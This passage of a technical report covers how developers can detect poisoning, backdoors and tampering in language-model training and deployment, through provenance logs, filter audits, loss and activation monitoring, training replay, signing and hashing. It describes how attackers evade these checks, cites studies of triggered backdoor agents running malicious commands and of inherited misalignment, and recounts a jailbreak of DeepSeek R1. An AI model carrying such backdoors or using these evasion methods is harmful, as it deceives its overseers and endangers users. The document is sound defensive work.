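Provenance records can improve these odds for the large dataset if the poisoned documents share an origin. Suppose one person posted all 250 from a new account in a single afternoon. The developer has recorded the source address, account and time of each document, and searches for accounts less than a week old that contributed more than 100 documents in a day. If the search returns 400 accounts, a reviewer can read ten documents from each, or 4,000 in total, which is fewer than in the random audit. The sample is certain to include poison if every document from the bad account is poisoned. An attacker who mixed in many clean documents would be more likely to escape detection.

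Plenty of honest people open new accounts or post a lot in one day, so none of these fields is suspicious alone. The search works because few accounts do both. It also requires the developer to keep the fields through every cleaning step. Many pipelines merge documents into large files, and if that step drops the account names, nobody can group the documents by author afterwards.

An attacker can defeat the search by spreading the documents out. If 250 accounts each post one document over the course of a year, no account or day stands out. Lapsed domains are cheap, and each comes with a history that makes it look established. The purchase dates might still expose the attacker if many of the domains changed hands in the same week, but a patient attacker could stagger the purchases too.

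The documents would still share the trigger. A developer could search for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated sources, but quotations, legal notices and product names also recur, so the search would produce many false alarms.

### Text that another model wrote

Reading the training data does not help if the harmful text looks innocent. Cloud and colleagues (2025, 2026) reported such a case, subliminal learning. They instructed a model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), researchers in such experiments remove the instruction and any recognisable cues before they train a second model (the student) on the output. The student came to prefer owls anyway. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that a student can inherit misalignment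 (behaviour that conflicts with its developer's intentions) in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes it, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output will, on average, move the student's weights towards the teacher's. In a small demonstration, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits far better than chance without ever seeing a digit's label.

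Removing visible clues from training data may not stop a preference from passing to the student model. *A balloon effect* (2026) compares students trained on numbers written by two teacher models, one that prefers ravens and one that prefers snails. When the researchers evened out the number choices that visibly carried the preference, they detected no reduction in transfer, which stood at 104% of its previous level. What the student learned still depended on which teacher had written the numbers. The inherited trait can also differ from the teacher's. In tests with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picked up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own.

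To make this risk possible to judge, logs should include the generating model's system prompt and a hash of its weights as well as its name. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with an added system prompt, so the logged name would be the same for harmless numbers and for numbers that pass on the preference. For the company in the running example, the worst case is a vendor that used a tampered copy of the same open-weight model to write its records, because the teacher and student would then have nearly the same weights.

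*Trait-Direction Drift* reports much weaker transfer between different models. But text from an unrelated model can still be unsafe. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden traits that passed between model families even after the text was filtered, and recommends combining provenance records with audits of the finished model.

Egan and colleagues have a method for finding an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method compares how a model's weights change when the model trains on several datasets from the same teacher, because the trait recurs across the datasets while the subject matter varies. To use it, a developer would need to know which datasets came from the same teacher, which is another reason to record which model generated each dataset.

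In a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research organisation Forethought is particularly concerned about text generated midway through a training run. It suggests that an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor harmless-looking data to that model. It proposes that developers train on such data only after they have tracked and vetted its origin.

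### Checking the filter

Most developers filter their data to remove spam, malicious text and other unwanted material, so an attacker may find it easier to weaken the filter than to hide from it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that people with internal access can study the filter and write poisoned examples to get past it. They also think developers probably underestimate the risk from insiders and therefore vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data.

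A log of filter changes should record the old and new rules, who made the change, who approved it and why. It should also record how many documents the filter removes from each source. If an insider adds a rule that exempts one small programming forum, the overall removal rate will barely change, but the forum's own rate will fall to zero.

The developer can also test the filter by deliberately adding known bad documents, called planted samples, to the incoming data. If the filter normally removes about 190 of 200 planted samples, chance alone will change that number by only a few from day to day. A drop to 170 would mean that something had broken, even if nobody had logged a change. These figures are invented to illustrate how the two checks would respond to the forum exemption.

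| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted samples removed | 190 of 200 | 191 of 200 |
| All documents removed | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Forum documents removed | 18% | 0% |

The planted samples miss the exemption because none of them appear to come from the forum. They would be more useful if the developer spread them across many sources and types of poison, but they can only test for attacks that somebody has thought of. The filter log covers this gap if the developer counts removals by source.

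Planted samples are real poison, so the developer should list their hashes and have a second program remove any that get through the filter. If the developer plants 200 samples and the filter removes 190, the second program should find the other ten. If it finds only seven, three may have reached the training data. The list also has to be secret, since an insider who had it could write a filter that blocked only the planted samples.

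Detailed filter logs create a similar risk, because anyone who can read them can learn what gets through. Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of the filter so that an attacker can't refine poisoned data to get past it. Developers should also log every use of the filter outside the normal pipeline. The log would then show if someone submitted hundreds of slightly different versions of one document, though this could be an engineer debugging the filter rather than an attacker testing it.

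### Reported cases

The Australian Signals Directorate states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but names no case. It cites joint reporting on AI data security, probably the guidance *AI Data Security*, which the US cyber-security agency CISA released in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists web-crawled images and expired domains among the guidance's supply-chain risks. Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker could exploit both, but they looked for signs that anyone had and found none.

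The best-known specific claim of tampered training data concerns DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne present it as an established attack, but their only source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), and Pliny wrote the alleged poison himself. He had a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny by name and asked the model to free itself as he had freed others. The model had no internet connection at the time, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained it on the repository.

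That is possible, since the repository was public and model developers collect a lot of code from GitHub. But the post contains no training records and no confirmation from DeepSeek. The model could have learned about Pliny from other websites, or the prompt could have worked as an ordinary jailbreak that did not depend on the training data. Replacing his name with an invented one could have tested the second explanation. Even if DeepSeek trained on the repository, that would not show that the repository caused the behaviour.

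A similar claim from around the same time had a different cause. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. By his own account, the model's search tool fetched text he had put online months earlier, so the text entered through a live search rather than training. Some observers still described it as poisoning. A log of the model's tool calls would distinguish a live search from poisoned training data, because it would contain the search and the page it returned.

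For R1, the most useful evidence would be DeepSeek's collection and filter logs. If they contained the repository's address, a date before training and an entry showing that its files had passed the filter, they would prove that the text reached the model. DeepSeek would then have to train a comparison model without those files to find out whether they caused the behavior.

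## What can measurements from a training run reveal?

A training program records measurements as it runs, mainly so engineers can tell whether the job is running properly. The two they watch most are the training loss, averaged over each batch of data, and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the adjustment at each step. They also test saved checkpoints periodically. With more effort, they can record the loss on each example or the model's internal activations.

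How much training measurements reveal depends on the type of tampering. Crude sabotage, such as code that scrambles part of the training text, damages the whole model. Changing the data mixture alters what the model is good at, while a small backdoor leaves the model nearly unchanged.

| Measurement | Crude sabotage | Changed data mixture | Small backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Jumps or stops falling | Shifts slightly and stays there | Moves less than it normally does between batches |
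| Gradient norm | Spikes or collapses | May shift slightly | Little or no visible change |
| Loss on each example | High on most examples | Changes little for any one example | Often falls unusually fast on the poisoned examples |
| Test scores at checkpoints | Fall | Rise in some subjects and fall in others | Stay normal unless a test contains the trigger |
| Internal activations | Change broadly | Drift | May change in ways that are hard to recognise |

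### Why the average loss misses a small backdoor

Suppose a language model trains on batches of 4 million tokens, and its loss normally varies by about 0.01 from one batch to the next. Forum posts make up 5% of the data and have a loss of 3.2, while everything else has a loss of 2.4, so the average is 2.44. If an insider triples the forum share to 15%, the average rises to 2.52 and stays there. This increase of 0.08 is eight times the normal variation, so an engineer would probably notice it.

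Now suppose an attacker adds poisoned documents of about 1,700 tokens each, and the model's loss on them is 5 higher than on ordinary text. One of these documents raises the average for its batch by

1,700 × 5 / 4,000,000 ≈ 0.002,

or a fifth of the normal variation. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model would affect at most 250 of about 65,000 steps.

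If all 250 poisoned documents landed in the same batch, the loss would jump by about 0.5. But Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples to work when each poisoned batch contained more of them. An attacker who spreads the documents across batches therefore needs fewer of them and is harder to notice.

The loss at the end of training is no better a guide. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion parameters. In one group of four runs with the same data but different random seeds, the final losses were within 0.007 of each other, yet the trigger worked 23% of the time in one model and 99.7% in another.

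Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The backdoor survived all the later training that made the model an agent. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran a malicious command in roughly 92% of attempts when the user's request contained the trigger, an ordinary-looking file path. It performed no worse on requests without the trigger, so a developer could have tested every checkpoint without seeing a drop in scores.

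### Loss and gradients for individual examples

A poisoned example barely affects an average, but it may stand out when measured alone. A trigger that always leads to the same output is an easy pattern to learn, so the loss on poisoned examples tends to fall quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this to defend image classifiers. Early in training, the program pushes the loss on each example towards a set value, but the loss on poisoned examples still drops below it. The program sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the model to unlearn them. This worked even when half of the data was poisoned.

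*BackdoorBench* (2024) confirms that models usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, but in some tests of a common attack, the poisoned examples' loss was no lower. The gap grows with the amount and strength of the poison, so weak attacks are harder to detect by their loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that some harmless examples end up with losses as low as the poisoned ones, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups. Its method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, trains the model to unlearn the rest, and then sorts the data again. The poisoned share of the low-loss group rises with each round.

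These methods suit training runs that repeat the same examples many times. Developers often train a large language model on most of its pretraining documents only once, so individual documents have no curve to follow. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and developers often go through them several times.

Gradients can flag an example before training even starts. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculated how each fine-tuning example would change the model's output layer. They then measured whether the change was concentrated in one direction or spread over many. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the change in its 16 strongest directions, the score is

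−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 when a single direction accounts for everything and 1 when all 16 directions contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from them at the same time.

The method found every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model. It also flagged many clean examples. On WebQA, a question-and-answer dataset, the published scores imply that more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. Discarding these did little damage to the finished model, so a developer might accept losing them.

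For the company in the running example, checking 200,000 vendor records would take one to three hours at the reported speed of 20–50 milliseconds each. But 250 poisoned records would be only 0.125% of its data, well below the 1% to 90% that Zhao and colleagues tested. The method normally sets its cut-off at the dip between a clean peak and a poisoned peak in the scores, and 250 records might be too few to form a visible peak. Every attack in the tests also taught the model to add the same invitation to click a malicious link. A backdoor that made subtle changes to code could leave a different pattern in the gradients.

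### Signs inside the model

Internal activations can change while a model's answers still look normal. Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that splits activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

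"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. Misaligned behaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. When only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations was already substantially more active. This feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects tested.

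This shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioural test does. But the researchers compared separate models, each trained on a different mixture, so we can't conclude that the feature gives early warning within a single run.

Wang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. To find the feature, they ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had grown after fine-tuning, then strengthened the top 1,000 to see which made the model misbehave. That second step requires a test for the misbehaviour. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three related ones still came within the top 100. A person could examine 100 features by hand, but would not know which mattered. They acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, with a known problem, ready-made test questions and a short period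 of fine-tuning.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed activations through individual runs. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, they give the model instructions that encourage a trait, such as honesty, and instructions that discourage it. The difference between the average activations gives a direction for that trait. They do this for seven traits, including harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy.
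2. Every ten steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction.
3. A predictor, trained on earlier runs whose outcome they know, converts the seven numbers into an expected rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags the checkpoint if that rate is above 6%.

They tested the predictor on 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to train it, and compared it with simpler measurements. One was a persona vector, a single direction for an "evil" character, based on a method Chen and colleagues published in 2025.

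| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | Safe checkpoints flagged, of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |
| Overall change in activations | 52 | 5 |
| Persona vector | 8 | 64 |
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |

The monitor did far better than the training loss, but it rarely gave early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes less compute than the full behavioural test, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint and save the full test for those it flags.

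The predictor also needs examples of the problem in its training data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the datasets of harmful advice and dangerous sports tips, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. Moving the monitor to a larger model without recalibrating it could raise the miss rate further. On one 14-billion-parameter model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward.

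The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. This is a serious weakness for the company in the running example, because if an attacker had tampered with the weights it downloaded, the monitor would measure changes from a compromised starting point. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors, which might not produce unusual activations on prompts without the trigger.

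A large change in activations is not necessarily harmful either. When the researchers trained a Llama model on safe answers to the same sports questions, its activations moved 72% as far as they did with the dangerous answers. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), an internal signal in a small image model diverged from the normal pattern in a run that went on to improve. An alarm based on change alone would have flagged that run, though the study is weak evidence because it used only one run per condition.

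Checkpoints also have to be close enough together to show when a backdoor starts working. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a backdoor that passed from one model to another through training. The trigger almost always failed for a long period, then its success rate rose quickly and levelled off. The timing of the rise varied with the random seed. A developer who saved checkpoints too far apart could know that the rise happened between two of them but not which data caused it.

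Progress on the intended task may already have levelled off by the time misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested fine-tuned models every five steps and found that, on average, 93% of the task learning came before emergent misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the developer could have stopped training before that point and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Doing so requires testing for misalignment as well as task performance during training.

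### How many anomalies are innocent

Ordinary faults are frequent in training, which makes it harder to attribute an alarm from any of these measurements to a compromise. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that many sudden jumps in the loss come from the model's design, its settings or poor data. Hardware also fails often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list unexpected interruptions totaling 678 in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. Hardware failures caused 78% of them. At 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes.

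Frequent failures make it easier to hide a substituted checkpoint, which a job loads only when it restarts. An unexplained restart might prompt questions in a small job, but on a cluster with 80 failures a day, an insider could wait for the next failure instead of causing a restart.

Silent data corruption, where a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, is the fault that looks most like tampering. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from it in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Those six were 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). In a newer and larger Meta training job, the share was 5.5%, or 37 interruptions, although that count also includes other numerical errors.

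Meta traced all 37 cases to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Someone who saw only the weights might reasonably suspect that a person had edited them. The engineers worked out which machine held those parameters and used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty.

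Faults that stop the job are much easier to trace. Meta's monitoring tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and when Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A machine that has stopped responding stands out from thousands that are still working, but one that makes small arithmetic errors or trains on poisoned data is harder to spot because it runs as fast as the others.

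Insiders sometimes interfere with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that the interference did not affect its commercial products or large language models, and that claims on Chinese social media of much greater damage were seriously exaggerated. Training logs could help settle such a dispute by showing which jobs loaded the intern's code and how much computing time they used. Engineers could then rerun those jobs without his changes to see what difference the changes made.

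### Rerunning part of the training

Meta found some of its faulty servers by having servers repeat the same training steps on the same data and comparing their checkpoints. Engineers switched off the faster calculation methods that can give slightly different answers each time, so any server whose checkpoint differed from the rest was suspect.

The same technique can check a finished run for tampering. The developer stores the random seeds, the order of the data and regular checkpoints. To check a segment, the developer loads the checkpoint from its start, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the checkpoint from its end. If the two differ, either the segment was not run as recorded or a machine made an error.

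Suppose an insider at the company in the running example replaces the checkpoint at step 120 of the fine-tuning job. If the insider also logs the replacement's hash, the saved and loaded hashes will match. The company can still rerun the job from its checkpoint at step 100. If the rerun produces different weights at step 120, the recorded checkpoint did not come from those steps. Repeating the rerun on another machine would help to rule out a hardware fault, because a mismatch caused by a faulty machine should disappear, while a substituted file would still not match.

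Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this idea for an outside auditor who does not trust the developer. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so they use tests that need less computation to decide which segments to rerun. One test measures the distance between the weights in neighbouring checkpoints. When they spliced together two training runs of a small GPT-2 language model, that distance jumped at the join.

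An attacker can hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that move gradually from one run to the other. To catch this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each piece of training data, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on text the model has not seen − loss on this piece.

In a genuine run, the average for each segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, then fades. The invented checkpoints had no such peak. In the simply spliced run, the model had not memorized the segments before the join. The test works with only 1% of the data, and the researchers estimate that their new checks take 1.3% of the original training computation. Rerunning one of the 18 segments in their GPT-2 run would add about 5.6%.

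They also stop a dishonest developer from inventing data afterwards to fit the finished weights. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples, and the seed determines the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

Secretly added data is harder to catch. The memorisation test cannot detect it because the auditor does not have the extra documents. When the researchers added 5% undeclared programming code to one segment, the weights moved further than usual, and rerunning the segment confirmed the mismatch. But they warn that a modest addition to only a few segments could go undetected, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

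### Different chips, different answers

Small changes can escape detection partly because two runs that nobody has tampered with may not match exactly. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of GPU divide up the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders. The small differences that result grow over thousands of training steps.

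Choi and colleagues deal with this by accepting an approximate match. They calculate an error by dividing the distance between the original and rerun weights by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units in each run and finished 0.3 apart, the error is 3%. The auditor has to choose the largest error to accept, and an attacker may be able to make a small but harmful change that stays below it.

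*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the differences that arise when an auditor repeats a training run on a different type of GPU. The trainer calculates at higher precision and rounds each layer's result to normal precision. This eliminates most discrepancies, but a value very close to a rounding boundary may still round up on one chip and down on another. The trainer logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. On three types of GPU, the finished models were identical bit for bit.

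When two runs can match exactly, the two sides can compare short hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they check whether the hashes at the halfway checkpoint also differ, then repeat this on the half where the runs separated. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the interval where the runs first differ.

The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. At that rate, a 60-day run would take the trainer 72 to 84 days, and the auditor would have to repeat all of it to find the first difference with this method. Srivastava and colleagues used an unoptimised prototype on models with up to 117 million parameters, and had not yet adapted the method to training spread across many machines. The rounding log for their GPT-2 model took up about 20 MB per step, on top of the storage that any replay needs. A developer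 that checks its own work can avoid much of this overhead by using the same type of GPU, since Srivastava and colleagues could repeat runs exactly on matching hardware.

### Honest training on poisoned data

Even an exact replay only confirms that the recorded inputs and steps produced the recorded weights. If the inputs were poisoned, the replay reproduces the backdoor. The results for the fine-tuning job in the running example would be as follows.

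| Tampering | Result of the replay |
|---|---|
| The vendor's data contained poisoned records | Weights match, because the replay uses the same records |
| The downloaded weights contained a backdoor | Weights match, because the replay starts from the same file |
| A malicious package altered the data as the job read it | Weights match if the replay uses the same package and differ if it uses a clean one |
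| Someone replaced a checkpoint during the job | Weights differ |

The company should therefore install the software for a replay from a separate, trusted source instead of reusing the container image from the original job. A clean copy of the package would read the real data, and the weights would start to differ from the original run's at the first altered batch.

If the company suspects the vendor's records, it can train a comparison model without them. This is practical for a fine-tuning job of 200 steps. For a model that took 60 days to pretrain, the comparison could take another 60 days, so the developer would need strong grounds for suspicion first.

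## How can records show that a finished model was altered or swapped?

A model's weights should stop changing once training ends, so a hash comparison can show whether the file in use is still the one the developer released. One comparison is not enough, because someone could replace the file on a model hub, during the download, or on the disk of the machine that serves it.

### From release to service

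A full set of checks works like this:

1. At release, the developer hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature.
3. After downloading the model, the user verifies the signature, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.
4. The serving system repeats the comparison just before it loads the model.
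5. While the model is in service, a scheduled job hashes the files again.

Each check should log the time, the machine, the expected hash, the actual hash and the signer's identity. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as soon as training finishes and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. It also recommends verifying the model as close as possible to its use.

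*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. One signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid.

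Suppose the company in the running example checks its fine-tuned model, 73f2, every week. These log entries are invented.

| Time | Check | Hash found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September, 19:47 | Training job saves the model | 73f2 |
| 15 September, 09:10 | Serving machine downloads it | 73f2 |
| 15 September, 09:25 | Serving program loads it | 73f2 |
| 22 September, 03:00 | Weekly check of the disk | 73f2 |
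| 29 September, 03:00 | Weekly check of the disk | b60d |

The file changed between the last two checks. Users may not have received answers from the altered model, because the serving program loaded the good copy on 15 September and kept it in memory. If the program restarted on 25 September without checking the file, exposure could have begun then. The company therefore needs its restart log as well as its hash log.

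### What the checks cost

Hashing a model as it downloads adds almost no time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this with files the size of real models. A 140 GB file, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, took 2,220 seconds to download, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing the file after the download instead raised the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. For a 14 GB file, the separate pass added 7%.

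The test machine's disk handled only about 130 MB per second, so the processor could easily keep up. On much faster storage, hashing might take longer than the download. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify a signature, although that should not depend on the model's size.

The check before loading is harder to overlap with other work. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and fills 8.6 GB. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take about 50 minutes. Ordinary SHA-256 is slow on large files because each step needs the result of the one before.

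Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU and uses a Merkle tree, which lets it compute many hashes at once. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds. For GPT2-XL, the process needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory.

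The final hash of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so a user can't compare Sentry's result with a hash from a download page. The developer has to sign the tree's hash. Sentry can also record a hash for each layer, which would show whether fine-tuning had changed only the intended layers. Gan and Ghodsi did not test models larger than GPT2-XL, so the speed-up for today's largest models is unknown.

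### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the manifest. If the hashes also match, the files have not changed since. As with a plain hash, this does not show that the model was sound when the developer signed it.

Developers can sign other claims, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. CoSAI warns that attackers who steal a signing key can sign malicious files with it. Certificates that expire quickly reduce this risk, and a public transparency log of signatures can help a key's owner notice misuse.

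An attacker may be able to swap a model without the signing key. Kliukovkin points out that an older version of a model, perhaps one with a known flaw, still has a valid signature. So does a different model from the same developer. A user who checks only the signer's identity would accept either, so the check should specify the model's name and version, or the exact hash.

An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature, which defeats the check if the serving system only logs a warning and continues. Kliukovkin recommends refusing to start the model after any failure, including a missing signature or a crash in the verification program. The attacker could then take the service offline by deleting the signature, but Kliukovkin considers that better than running an unverified model.

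A model file can also be changed after it is checked but before it is used. On KServe, the open-source serving platform that Kliukovkin studied, a separate program downloads the model before the serving program starts. If only the serving program restarts, the download program does not run again, so a check placed there would miss any changes that another program with access to the same storage had made since the download.

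By 2026, model signing was further along than signature verification. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) wants users to check signatures when a model reaches a hub, when they deploy it and when they build another model from it. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that signature checks on downloads still had to be enforced manually. A cluster add-on can verify signatures on selected workloads, but his proposal to build the check into KServe was still under review.

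### Quantised, converted and merged models

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the file that the developer signed. Quantising a model changes its hash, and so does converting it to another file format, even if every weight keeps its value. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and produces a file that matches none of the originals.

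CoSAI says that whoever makes a derived model must sign it anew. For a merged model, the attestation should include the hash of every parent and the proportions used. If the company in the running example quantised its model, the record could look like this:

```
record:         quantisation job q-0031
input weights:  sha256 73f2...
output weights: sha256 8e15...
program:        release, compiler, processor type, build settings
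precision:      list for every block of weights, sha256 c41a...
calibration:    file sha256 0b97...
signed by:      the conversion service
```

This explains why the serving system loaded 8e15 when the training job produced 73f2, but it does not prove that the conversion was honest. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file as easily as an untampered one. To check the converter's work, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get the same hash.

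One study examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. None recorded the compiler, processor type and build settings needed to repeat the conversion reliably, partly because the format has no field for them. Only 19 named the release of the conversion program. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the models, so missing source files were not the main obstacle to repeating the conversion.

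Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. Using only the published descriptions, they matched one. They matched seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor after supplying two missing details:

- the precision the publisher had chosen for each block of weights
- whether the compiler had combined multiplication and addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice

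The eighth file came from an older release of the program, and the right settings were never found. All four repositories belonged to one publisher, so the success rate could differ for other publishers.

The conversion program also uses a calibration file, which contains statistics about which weights matter most, to decide how to round the weights. When the researchers recalculated these statistics from the same text, the values differed by a median of about 0.006%. That was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised model. Whoever converts a model therefore has to publish the original calibration file and include its hash in the attestation.

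As with replayed training, accepting an approximate match would let an attacker hide changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary differences between machines, and their statistical test missed a carefully placed edit. Switching off the combined operation made newly quantised files identical on both types of machine they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. Even then, an exact match rules out tampering only during conversion, because the original model could already have been compromised.

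### Changes in memory

File hashes cannot detect a change made after the model has loaded. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory, but Gan and Ghodsi designed it to catch earlier tampering. An operator could hash the weights again later and compare the result with the hash from loading, provided the serving program has not converted or rearranged them in the meantime.

Changing a single bit can greatly alter one of a model's weights. In the common 16-bit format, five of a number's bits store its exponent. Flipping the highest of these in a small weight multiplies that weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Flipping the number's lowest bit would change the same weight by less than 0.1%.

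Faulty hardware can flip bits in memory, but so can an attacker. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. A program sharing the card could damage another user's model without writing to its weights. The file on disk would stay the same, so its hash would still match.

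Error-correcting memory is the main defence against flipped bits. It stores extra check bits with the data, which let it repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. The GPU counts both the errors it repairs and those it can only detect, and operators can include these counts in their telemetry.

| Event | Corrected errors | Uncorrected errors | Hash of weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit, repaired | Rises | No change | Matches |
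| Two flipped bits in one group | No change | Rises | Differs, if the program is still running |
| A program overwrites a weight | No change | No change | Differs |
| One flipped bit with error correction off | No count | No count | Differs |

A sudden rise in corrected errors could mean a failing chip or an attempted Rowhammer attack. An operator cannot tell which from the counters alone and would need to know which other programs were using the card at the time. A count of zero does not rule out tampering, because when a program overwrites a weight in the normal way, the memory calculates new check bits for the new value and has no error to report. The counters also miss chips that make arithmetic mistakes, like the faulty machines in Meta's training jobs, unless the fault is in the memory itself.

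### Prompts, templates and wrapper files

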